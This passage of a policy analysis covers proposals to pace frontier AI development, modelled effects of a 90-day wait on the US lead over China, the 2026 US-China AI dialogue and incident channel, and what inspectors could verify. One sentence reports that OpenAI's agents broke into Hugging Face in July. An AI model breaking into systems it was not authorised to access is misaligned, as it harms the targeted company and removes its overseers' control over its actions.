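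Amodei gave details in November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law requiring frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

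On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

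A single limit on perplexity would make a treaty with China simpler to write. But inspectors can measure perplexity only on models they have access to, so the limit would not constrain a model that a laboratory hid from them.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," the term for an industry turning the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. If every leading lab has to slow down, each also saves some of the cost of competing.

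The waiting period, though, is poorly suited to shutting out competitors, because it would apply to the companies with the strongest models and give the others time to catch up. Sacks's charge is more plausible for the other requirements, which could burden any small companies the law covered. Congress could address this by limiting those requirements to the few laboratories that train the most powerful models.

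### What a 90-day wait would cost

In early December, the best public American model was about 93 days ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model. If the wait stopped all American progress while China continued at its usual speed, a 60-day wait would leave 33 days of that lead, and a 90-day wait would leave three. If the lead is really seven months, a 90-day wait would use up about 42% of it. Waiting after every major model would reduce the lead further, and with a 93-day lead, two 60-day waits would put the United States behind.

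This calculation overstates the loss in two ways. Amodei's wait would not stop research, since a laboratory could keep working with its older models. China would also slow down, because it learns partly from American ideas and models. Gan's simplest formula gives the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped completely:

catch-up time = lead × [−ln(1 − d) / d]

Here d is the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. If d is 40%, a 93-day lead lasts about 119 days, so China would still be 29 days from catching up after a complete 90-day halt. If d is 80%, the lead lasts about 187 days, and China would still be 97 days from catching up. Nobody has measured d, but Chinese companies' reliance on distillation suggests it is well above zero.

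Models that companies keep private could make the real American lead longer or shorter than the lead in public models. Suppose the public lead is about three months, and the best private American models are four months ahead of the public ones, while China's are one month ahead. The real lead is then about six months, and the United States could wait 90 days and still be ahead. If the figures for private models were reversed, the United States would have no lead.

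More compute would help American companies recover from a pause. In one of Gan's examples, the leader stays paused for 36 months while the follower cheats. The follower passes the point where the leader stopped, but the leader still reaches the finish first, less than four months after it restarts. China would be harder to overtake than this follower, which does its own research at only 13% of the leader's speed.

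Gan also tested a rule, similar to Amodei's wait, that makes researchers use models from some months earlier. It lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But when only the leader adopted the rule, the chance that either country would cause one rose from 80% to 87%. The rule slowed the leader mostly near the end, when models were most dangerous, and this let a less careful follower catch up.

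A rule that raised the share of its compute that the leader spends on safety from 5% to 25%, by taking compute from customers, did better. It cut the chance of catastrophe to 57% without reducing the lead. Both results again assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. Even so, a country worried about its lead has reason to ask its companies for more safety research before it asks them to wait.

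### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Two years later, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping to hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry briefing reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 24, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had just held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the ministry's remarks but not what the two sides discussed.

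After Xi's visit to Washington that week, each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In both accounts, the two countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the American government calls the technology "super intelligence," or SI, in its account, while the Chinese government calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the American term.

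Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't show that the governments plan to discuss systems far more capable than people, let alone limit them.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar case. By mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

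A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. If this leads to lines that both armed forces use routinely, officials may be more willing to use the AI channel in an emergency.

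Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the plans in more detail than the official texts do. In a speech on November 10, he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

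It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. The two governments had promised another exchange, "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. On November 17, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but a leaders' meeting is not a working session of the dialogue.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from that interview. One is that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions." The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

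This understanding rests on Bessent's description, which is weaker than a text both governments have approved. Biden and Xi used official statements in November 2024 to affirm that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A written version of the new understanding would cover far more than that affirmation. The two governments could produce one in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

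### Two views of global rules

Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration is even less willing to accept rules from an international body. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

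Xi has presented China as a supporter of global rules. In October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, under which AI should always remain under human control and the United Nations would have a large role. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

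The two leaders agree more on human control than on who should write the rules. Bessent also spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command." But a government can support human control in principle and still build systems that people can't control. Neither leader has accepted a limit on training, the process that would produce such systems.

China's diplomacy serves its interests too. Countries that adopt Chinese models and standards become customers, and they may support Beijing in international bodies. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. Chinese officials who share that view may see little reason to offer concessions.

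### Would Beijing keep its word?

China has a reason to want an American slowdown, since a country that is behind gains when the leader stops. It might also offer cooperation on AI in return for looser chip controls. The first dialogue took place within the trade talks, where negotiators can easily make that exchange. Such a deal would be bad for the United States if China got more chips immediately and promised restraint that nobody could check.

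Past agreements justify caution. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections to expose cheating, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. But it largely complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American inspectors watch the Soviets destroy missiles in the late 1980s.

Beijing also has reason for doubt. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the United States wants safety or only wants China to stay behind. They also know that a new president can abandon an agreement that Congress never approved.

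An agreement does not require good motives, though, because China's leaders have their own reason to fear a loss of control. In Gan's model, neither country trusts the other or cares about its welfare, but each complies because a race would be worse and cheating is likely enough to fail. But the model requires both governments to take the danger seriously, and it is uncertain whether either does.

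### What inspectors could check

A promise to hold back is only as good as the other side's ability to check it. Without any new inspections, outsiders can already check some promises much better than others:

| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Whether incidents that become public were reported | Incidents that stay secret |
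| Test models before release | Published test results and the behavior of open-weight models | Private models and unpublished tests |
| Limit large data centers | Their location, size and approximate power supply | The exact number of chips and what the chips are doing |
| Stop training above a set size | Very little | Almost any run inside an existing data center |
| Keep people in military decisions | Published policy | Whether a person can really stop the system in combat |

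Even the number of chips at a site is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's high and low estimates for Huawei's Horinger site differ by 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3. An inspector with only satellite images could not rule out a run of that size at Horinger, and would not see Chinese work on rented chips in other countries.

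Plan A would close some of these gaps. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and large training runs could take place only in clusters the inspectors had approved. A full count would make it much harder to hide a large run. Gan treats it as an open question whether these measures would work technically.

Better algorithms are harder to inspect than chips, because researchers can develop some of them on small clusters. A country could obey a limit on training while secretly finding ways to train more efficiently once the limit ended. Inspectors could ask for research records, but a laboratory could omit its most important results.

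Besides costing money, inspection can expose secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who can read a laboratory's training records, for example, could learn how to copy its model. Gan's game leaves out this risk, so a real agreement might fail even where the game predicts success.

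The governments could start with steps that reveal few secrets. They could send regular test messages through the incident channel, publish a shared definition of an incident, and have experts from both countries run the same safety tests on open-weight models. These steps would show whether the two sides can carry out a small agreement before they attempt one that requires either to stop, though they would not detect a secret training run.
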